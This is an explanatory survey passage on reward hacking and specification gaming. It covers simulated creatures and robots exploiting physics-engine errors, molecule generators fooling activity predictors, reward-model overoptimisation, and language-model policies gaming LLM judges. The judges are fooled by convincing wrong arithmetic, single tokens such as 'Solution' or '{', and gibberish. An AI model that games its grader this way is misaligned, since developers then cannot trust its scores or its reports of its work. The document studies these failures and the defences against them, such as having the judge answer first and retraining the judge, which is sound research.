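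Finding such errors by comparing the formal and informal versions is difficult. On a set of 92 problems that included known errors, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its alarms were correct. Newer models may do better. Experts make mistakes too. One of the paper's main examples is a textbook exercise about linear maps on a finite-dimensional vector space, whose Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly write that the result needs this condition. The Lean version is more general than the exercise but still true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions, if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's library does.

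When a developer uses a model to compare each translation with the original problem, the score depends on that model's judgement. The LongCat team reports that its model, LongCat-Flash-Prover, correctly translated 100% of the miniF2F test problems into Lean. A problem counted as correctly translated if at least one of eight attempts compiled and a language model judged that it matched the original. For this result, LongCat-Flash-Prover could also run both checks as it worked and revise its translation until it passed. The team replaced benchmark statements it judged faulty with its own model's translations, which makes its theorem-proving scores harder to compare with other people's.

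### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The best 2026 results in formal mathematics avoid most of these problems. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked version in 11 days under one researcher's direction, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

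The proof is enormous, but readers can tell what it proves without reading all of it. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its formal version takes a line or two, uses only basic arithmetic, and leaves little room for a hidden mistake. Trail of Bits' bogus proof concerned the same theorem, so checking the statement alone could not have exposed it. The enormous proof develops the mathematics that the theorem needs, while the bogus one exploits a software fault that Lean's developers have since fixed.

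In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic components of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem is that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The statement itself takes work to check because it has to define every family and exception, and an error in one definition could change what the theorem means.

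The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, written by many mathematicians, and few people could claim to have checked all of it. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the formal version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that readers had missed for years. Someone had to repair them before the proof could pass Lean's checks.

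## Science and engineering: simulators and predicted measurements

A proof in Lean is finished once the checker accepts it, but a robot or a drug still has to work in the real world. Real trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly train systems for these tasks on calculated results. Optimisation tends to find the designs for which those calculations are wrong.

### From a real quantity to a score

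Suppose a developer wants a robot that swims fast. The real quantity is the robot's speed in water. A physical model replaces the robot with equations for its parts, its motors and the drag of the water. A computer usually can't solve these equations exactly, so a simulator advances them in small time steps. If that is still too slow, the developer can train a neural network to imitate the simulator. Each replacement makes trials faster but adds errors. In drug design, many networks skip the physical model and simulator and learn directly from laboratory measurements.

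Numerical errors can be tiny for one movement and enormous for another. The simplest way to take time steps is Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. Take a part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, with position x, velocity v and acceleration −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it swings. A step of length h gives

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

Without friction, the energy of a real spring, which is proportional to v² + ω²x², stays constant. Substituting the new values shows that each simulated step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow oscillation with ω = 1 gains about 1% in energy per second. A fast oscillation with ω = 20, about three cycles a second, gains 4% per step, so after one second its energy is about 50 times its original value.

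A developer who checked this simulator on slow movements would find it accurate. But training for speed would reward twitching, because the simulator wrongly adds energy to twitching movements. A simulator's accuracy on ordinary designs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the designs that optimisation selects.

### Bodies that exploited the physics engine

In the 1990s, some of Karl Sims's simulated creatures exploited errors in their simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story among others from researchers who use digital evolution, a method that repeatedly copies and varies designs, usually keeping those that score best. Sims's creatures were made of connected blocks, and their bodies and controllers could both evolve. The simulator used Euler's method at first, and some creatures exploited its errors to swim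 at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the robots used that push to vibrate across the floor.

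In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much stress on the plane or pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied such a large force that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, which earned a perfect score.

Correcting the simulator often worked. After Sims fixed the faults, the creatures evolved many realistic ways to move. But William Punch and a group of physicists had less success when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists ruled that out, but gave up on the project when the next results broke another physical law.

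A better simulator doesn't help when the score is wrong. Before Sims's creatures learned to walk, some grew tall and fell over, because the score was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. A real tower would fall the same way, so more accurate physics would not have fixed the problem.

Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they selected 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. The exploits also aren't limited to evolution. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, which could also occur outside a simulator. For instance, a traffic-routing system might find a security hole that its designers assumed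 did not exist. The comparison is fair, but a trick that depends on false physics stops working on a real robot, where people can see it fail, while a real security hole would keep working.

### Policies trained inside a learned model

A world model is a neural network that imitates an environment. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside one and then tested it in the real environment, a level of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the player survives for more than 750 steps on average.

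The training data came from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller then trained on these predictions rather than in the game itself. The world model produces probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks an outcome.

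| Temperature | Average survival in the world model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| (Random play) | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the world model stopped shooting, so the controller had nothing to dodge. It nearly always survived to the end there but did no better than random play in the real game. In other early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they formed. It also had access to the world model's internal state, an advantage Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing a game engine's memory.

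A higher temperature made the world model less predictable, so the controller could no longer rely on a particular mistake. The controller trained at 1.15 easily passed the 750-step threshold in the real game. Scores inside the world model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber found it by playing 100 real games at each setting, which is easy in Doom but would be expensive with a robot.

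DeepMind's MuZero also plans with a learned model, but it tests its plans in the real game throughout training. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out each new position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rules with a neural network for all three tasks. The network predicts only what the search needs, which is the likely moves, the value of the position and any immediate reward, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

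Real results correct the errors in MuZero's model, much as they correct AlphaZero's value estimates. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no such correction, and its world model was trained only on random play. MuZero shows that a system can learn the rules well enough to plan with them. It doesn't show that a system can succeed without an exact grader, because the real rules still determined which moves MuZero could make and who had won.

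This correction took a lot of real play. MuZero's best Atari results used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused old games needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Extra search helped less in Atari than in Go, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulated continuations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was because the model was less accurate.

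Robot developers want to know whether a learned simulator is good enough before they train in it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) suggests that short-term prediction error, the obvious check, can mislead them. The audit tested many learned simulators by training walking policies in them for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Only an already released simulator and lightly altered copies of it produced policies that walked. Policies from every simulator trained from scratch fell or stood still. In the larger comparison, which covered 19 simulators, prediction error one and eight steps ahead ranked them partly in reverse order of how useful they were for training.

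Running a known walking policy in each simulator gave a better ranking, but this was a secondary analysis, and the preregistered tests were inconclusive. The final trials also used a hand-built physics model instead of a robot, so they measured transfer from one simulator to another.

### From simulation to real robots

Many policies trained in ordinary physics simulators work on real robots. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking policy trained in simulation ran on TOCABI, a full-sized humanoid, without further training. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training fast enough that a developer could try a policy on a robot, correct the simulator and train again on the same day.

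The usual way to prepare a robot for the real world is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings from one trial to the next. Suppose a robot trains on a simulated floor whose friction coefficient is always 0.8, and learns a fast gait that slips on anything smoother. It will fall on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.6. If the simulator instead picks a value between 0.4 and 1.0 for each trial, the gait fails in about two-thirds of them, and training favours a more tolerant one. Like a higher temperature in the Doom experiment, the variation makes any single error in the simulator less useful to exploit.

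Domain randomisation can't supply physics that the simulator leaves out. The TOCABI policy was therefore also trained with disturbances to the forces at the robot's joints, to approximate effects that no simulator setting controls. *PolySim* (2025) trains each policy across several different simulators so that it can't depend on the quirks of one, though any error they all share would remain.

*Into My Arms* (2026) gives an example of a simulator assumption that varying friction would not have fixed. A robot called AIREC had to learn to move a body from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so policies learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. Engineers made the chair's simulated outline larger than the real chair, so that a policy that avoided the outline would not touch the real chair. The real robot's motors also responded differently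 from the simulated ones, and the robot had to move at a third of the training speed. The transfer still counts as a success, but it required engineers who knew which forces would be dangerous.

A small amount of real data can correct a specific weakness in a simulator. *ConCent* (2026) uses one real demonstration to work out which objects touched and when, then constrains training to follow that sequence. This stops the policy from exploiting contacts that never happen in reality. *Contact-UAN* (2026) keeps the simulator's physics and trains a network only on the difference between simulated and real motors. Both methods need less real data than learning a whole world model from scratch, but they don't correct other errors in the simulator.

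### Molecules that fool a predictor

A robot that has learned a trick that works only in simulation usually fails within seconds of its first real trial. A chemist has to make a molecule before testing it, so a design program can run for a long time on predicted properties alone.

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz et al., 2019) tested whether programs that design molecules improve the molecules or only their predicted activity. Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules, each labelled as active or inactive against a particular protein, and split each set in half. They trained two classifiers on the first half, differing only in their random seed, and a third on the second half. Three design programs then searched for molecules that one of the first two classifiers rated highly, while the other two classifiers served as controls.

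The first classifier's score kept rising while the two control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. All three should have risen together if the molecules were really improving, so Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of one classifier. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop improving.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. They set aside a tenth of each data set and found that the classifiers already disagreed about ordinary molecules. For EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block, the classifier trained on the other half of the data gave scores below 0.2 to molecules that the first classifier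 scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A search that picked high scorers, without exploiting anything new, would therefore produce much the same gap.

They then ran the programs on two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand, and the gap almost disappeared. They also started the search from molecules like those in the training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Even when all the scores agreed, some designs were useless as drugs, with features such as long chains of sulphur bonds.

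Langevin and colleagues make a good case that the predictors were unreliable from the start, though they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out exploitation. Under either explanation, the rising score was not evidence of better molecules. Their explanation also suggests an easy precaution, comparing predictors on held-out molecules before optimising against one.

A reference model trained on more data gives a stronger test. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, trained one predictor of activity against EGFR on 800 molecules and another on about 36,000. They used the first as the reward and the second as a check. The reward rose strongly during training, but the second predictor's score did not. On average, the first predictor overrated the molecules by about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly an eightfold error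 in the concentration needed.

### Penalties for leaving familiar ground

Predictors tend to be least reliable on molecules unlike their training data. Medina and Janet therefore had the predictor estimate its own uncertainty and gave uncertain molecules less influence on each training update. For example, a molecule with an uncertainty of 0.5 counts three times as much as one in the same batch with an uncertainty of 1.5. In their best case, this weighting raised the share of true hits from 50% to 75% and nearly doubled their number. They counted a hit as "true" if a model confirmed it, so these are not laboratory success rates. Adding uncertainty to the score instead worked less well with the EGFR predictor.

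Another experiment used a scoring function with artificial random errors that grew with distance from known molecules. Training moved towards the region where the errors were small, even without a penalty, as we would expect if a policy can't learn to trigger random errors. By contrast, the small EGFR predictor's errors were consistent, and training moved towards them.

A stricter method is to give a molecule no reward unless it is similar enough to at least one molecule in the predictor's training data. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) do this in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. They use Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules have 50 features between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.6.

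Researchers designed molecules to block EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. Each property had its own predictor, training data and limit. If all three limits are too strict, no molecule may satisfy them, so the researchers' program searched for workable values and chose 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. The designs shared a characteristic structure with known EGFR drugs, and one was an approved drug. Without the limits, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs.

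Simpler penalties can help too. *PairIT* (2026) modifies a starting molecule and penalizes changes that move too far from it. Removing that penalty cut the success rate to 0% on one task and 22% on another, because the policy settled on molecules that the predictor wrongly scored well. *OLEDLM* (2026), on materials for displays, reports that some outputs with good predicted properties weren't valid descriptions of molecules. A penalty raised the share of valid outputs from 88.5% to 97.4% without making the property predictions less accurate.

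When the score comes from docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein, a generator may add long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of drug design, notes that this raises the docking score but makes the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells. Requiring molecules to resemble known ones would probably prevent the worst cases, but it would also reject good novel molecules, which are often the ones a chemist most wants to find.

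### When the predictor is confident

An uncertainty penalty works only if the predictor is less confident where it is wrong. In protein design, the usual measure is a structure-prediction model's confidence in the shape it predicts for a protein. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes laboratory tests of 297 proteins designed using three strategies, one of which selected for this confidence. It concludes that structure confidence is a poor filter for choosing proteins that work.

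The evidence is more favourable for a narrower measure, the model's confidence about the surface where two proteins meet. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) reports that this confidence correlates with laboratory success, and uses it as a reward in its design method. But a correlation among existing designs does not show that the score will stay accurate once a program optimises for it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* draws the same distinction for small molecules. A flawed score does limited damage if developers use it only to rank finished designs, but a generator can learn to exploit the score when it is the target.

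Confidence scores also depend on how the model is run. In *Computational De Novo Design of Miniprotein Candidate Neutralizers* (2026), one set-up gave 50 designs an average confidence of 30.1 out of 100, and another gave the same designs 86.3. The second used the intended structure as a starting guess, and the study treats the first as unreliable. High confidence in a protein's shape does not mean the model predicts binding. Even with the second set-up, none of the 972 designs in the full screen reached the threshold of 0.60 for predicted binding, and the best scored 0.297.

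### What a few real measurements can do

Laboratory results avoid the errors of a predictor, but they also need interpreting. The binding test in *Confident and Wrong* could not measure binding weaker than a set limit. The analysis also excluded proteins that could not be produced in sufficient quantity, instead of counting them as failures, which reduced the 297 designs to 262. Excluding them is reasonable when the question is how well proteins bind, but if the same results served as a training reward, it would give the policy no reason to avoid such designs.

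The larger problem is that real tests cost much more than predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has $100,000, a prediction costs a tenth of a cent, and making and testing a molecule costs $1,000. Ten million predictions would cost $10,000, leaving enough for 90 real tests, or about one for every 111,000 predictions. If an automated laboratory cut the cost of a test to $100, the team could still afford only about one test for every 11,000 predictions.

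Suppose also that one molecule in 10,000 works, and that the predictor accepts all of those and 1% of the others. It accepts 1,000 molecules that work and about 100,000 that don't. If the team tests 90 accepted molecules at random, it can expect 0.9 successes and has a 41% chance of finding none. It could instead test 45, retrain the predictor on the results, and use the remaining 45 tests on molecules that the predictor still accepts. For the table, suppose that retraining removes nine-tenths of the accepted molecules that don't work.

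| Plan | Real tests | Share of accepted molecules that work | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 90 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Two rounds: before retraining | 45 | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Two rounds: after retraining | 45 | 9.1% | 4.1 |

The two-round plan finds about five times as many working molecules and costs almost the same, since rescoring the accepted ones costs only about $100. The 45 results are most likely to help this much if the wrong molecules are mostly of one kind, as with audits of a grader.

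Antoniuk, Li and colleagues tested this kind of loop in *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front* (2025), using quantum-chemistry simulations instead of laboratory tests. They repeatedly generated molecules, simulated them and retrained the predictor on the results. Of the methods they compared, only the loop produced molecules with properties beyond the range of the original data, by up to 0.44 standard deviations. The predictor's accuracy at classifying such molecules improved by 79%. When they also used the simulations to steer the generator towards stable molecules, the share of stable designs was 3.5 times that of the next-best method.

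These gains are substantial, and they came in the region where a fixed predictor is least reliable. But quantum chemistry is itself a calculation, and a molecule that is stable in simulation may still be difficult to make.

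## Learned judges and reward models

Developers often use a learned judge, a trained model that acts as the grader, for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as whether a summary is good or advice is sensible. They also use judges in mathematics, where a simple program may fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. A judge can grade almost any text, but a policy trained against it can learn to produce the texts that the judge grades wrongly.

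### How a model becomes a grader

One kind of judge is a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A reward model therefore learns what raters prefer, and if they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, it learns that too.

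The other kind is a language model instructed to grade an answer, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Without one, it can grade the answer without solving the problem first. Suppose a pupil has four boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15, and a solution reads "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 15 = 31". The method is right and the layout is tidy, so the solution looks correct, and only a judge that redoes the multiplication will catch the mistake. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge without a reference answer scores plausibility instead of correctness.

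### When the score rises and the quality falls

The standard measurement of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far a policy can optimise a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

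The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. One of the two methods they tested was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. They measured how far this moves the output from the original policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

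where α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = α/2β. As an invented example, take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best of about six answers has a gold score of 0.75, the best of about 150 reaches the peak of 1, and the best of about 22,000 is back at 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked when they went up to 60,000.

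Simple noise doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, high-scoring answers would usually be worse than their scores suggested, but higher scores would still mean better answers on average. If quality and noise had equal variance, half of any increase in score would, on average, reflect better quality. The fall must come from a different kind of noise, or from errors that depend on the answer and that optimisation can find.

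Proxies with more parameters and more data gave better results, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the original policy, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected best of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. Under the rule, developers should also increase K at the same rate as log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger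 one risks over-optimisation.

Real reward models generalise to answers they haven't seen, so the theory leaves out something important. But the rule fitted experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with an R² of 97–99%. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, so neither study shows exactly where the peak would be with human raters. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In other work they cite, cautious scoring or groups of reward models reduced the damage.

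### A policy that trains on its own verdicts

Developers can avoid collecting preferences by having a model grade its own answers. Zhou tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of answers to the same problem, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, to make answers like the accepted one more likely. Zhou also compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used this comparison.

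On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. These figures are averages of three runs, which differed little.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's usual reasoning and making it return a final answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, so that the judge would have plenty of wrong answers it could accept. Models in normal use get most of these problems right, so the experiment shows what can happen when a policy is often wrong, not how self-grading usually works out on easy mathematics.

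Training had made the policy's mistakes more convincing. On a smaller set of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The newly accepted answers were shorter and neatly structured, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the correct one and kept everything else the same, the judge's pass rate stayed level and accuracy rose by about three points. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation in its pass rate.

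The size of the gap has a simple limit. If s is true accuracy, the acceptance formula for any imperfect grader gives

pass rate − s = (1 − s)FPR − s·FNR

The false positive rate can't exceed 1 and the last term can't be negative, so the gap can't exceed 1 − s. With an accuracy of 0.20, the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap was about 0.74. The table uses accuracy before training to set the limit, which is valid as long as training does not lower accuracy.

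| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, on altered problems | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The limit exists because a judge can't pass more than 100% of the answers. It shows how bad the inflation could get, but doesn't predict that it will happen. A judge could do the most harm on problems the policy mostly gets wrong, which are often the ones developers most want to train on.

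### Why a panel doesn't help much

Accepting an answer only if several judges from different developers all agree is only a partial defence. Zhou had Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges grade the trained policy's wrong answers. The panel accepted 55% of them in the run Zhou describes as the most conservative, and 65% on average over three runs.

In that first run, the Qwen judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, Gemma 92% and Llama 57%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57). So most of the failure came from each judge's leniency. The overlap between their mistakes added another eight points, which left the panel hardly stricter than Llama alone.

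The judges' errors overlap because all three respond to how convincing an answer is. Suppose half of all wrong answers are convincing and half are clumsy, and each judge accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Instead, all three accept about 36%, nearly all of them convincing. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 73%. Majority votes and other ways of combining the verdicts have the same problem, since a more convincing answer is more likely to pass every judge.

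Using the panel as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. Other research also suggests that judges share many mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Making the judge answer first

When the prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the set of 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to accept only an answer that matched. The false positive rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer while it worked. In the pencil example, the judge would have to write 33 first, and 31 would not match.

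If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, a wrong answer can pass only when the judge makes the same mistake. The judge's false positive rate then can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The rate under the earlier prompt was 71.9%, so the judge's solution must have depended on the one it had just read. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well, with a false positive rate of about 1% on the full test set. When Zhou used that version as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The fix stopped the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

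The repair depends on a judge that can solve the problems. Here the judge and the policy were the same model. As the judge, it solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself, and as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, it solved 20%. A developer with such a judge could also have it write the reference answers in advance. The harder case is a policy working on problems its judge can't solve.

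In one test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and judges picked the programs they rated highest. When the model judged its own programs, the gap between the pass rate it gave and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16, though the chosen programs passed the hidden tests hardly more often. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

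The inflation doesn't always appear. There was none on TruthfulQA and little when the policy could reason. With Gemma as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs. It was weaker with Llama, whose judge accepted only 13% of wrong answers to begin with. The judge's instructions also matter a lot. When a Llama judge picked from the same 16 programs, its pass rate was 11 points too low with a strict prompt and 72 points too high with a lenient one. The repair needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or advice.

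### Tricks that fool a judge with the right answer in hand

Some judges fail even when they have a reference answer, which should make judging much easier. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking them correct even though many were just openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

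They then tried ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in other languages, on questions from five test sets. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge accepted, both on average and for the combination of answer and test set where it did worst.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
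| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (retrained judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The smaller Qwen judge did much better than the larger one. One possible reason is that a capable judge solves the question, finds that its solution matches the reference, and approves the answer without properly reading it. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut the larger Qwen's false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, though only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote helped the larger judge overall but tripled the smaller one's error rate.

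Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge resisted all ten tricks, none of which was in the new data, and matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with human graders.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones are much harder to fool. But retraining a judge on known tricks may not protect it from new ones. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers retrained judges on tricks that a search had found, and this prevented all eight training collapses they had seen before. A fresh search then found new tricks that worked 9–31% of the time.

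### Rules or models for checking mathematical answers

In mathematics, a rule-based checker can replace a learned judge. It extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference using fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that when three popular checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A checker might fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for instance. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and give answers in more varied forms.

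Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. Training with this hybrid gave an average score of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone.

Fine-tuning the small model to be a better judge made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but about 450 steps into the policy's training, the judge's rewards shot up while the true rewards fell. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy's best score was 55.6%, barely above that of the rules. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training, because the fixed set contains few answers like these.

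A judge that outputs only a verdict, without written reasoning, did much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.4 points of the true ones throughout a training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more ways to influence the judge, and that training on a plain yes or no teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant text. Zhou's judge also wrote something before its verdict, but it had to write its own final answer, which decided the verdict.

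Model-based checkers are still worth using when rules work badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based checkers and reports that a strong model-based checker becomes very important when answers are harder to verify. Rules may be good enough for competition problems with short numerical answers.

### Predicting which trick training will find

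Huang and colleagues noticed that the small model they started from also accepted many empty answers in tests, yet no policy exploited it in their training runs. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure. It is the number of times per training step that a trick earns a reward at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

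Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns less than one. The policy is therefore more likely to learn the first trick, even though an audit of the judge alone would flag the second.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges and 14 known tricks. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took over first. The trick that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six of those 12. In six further runs, they chose pairs of tricks so that exposure predicted one trick would take over first, while either the judge's error rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

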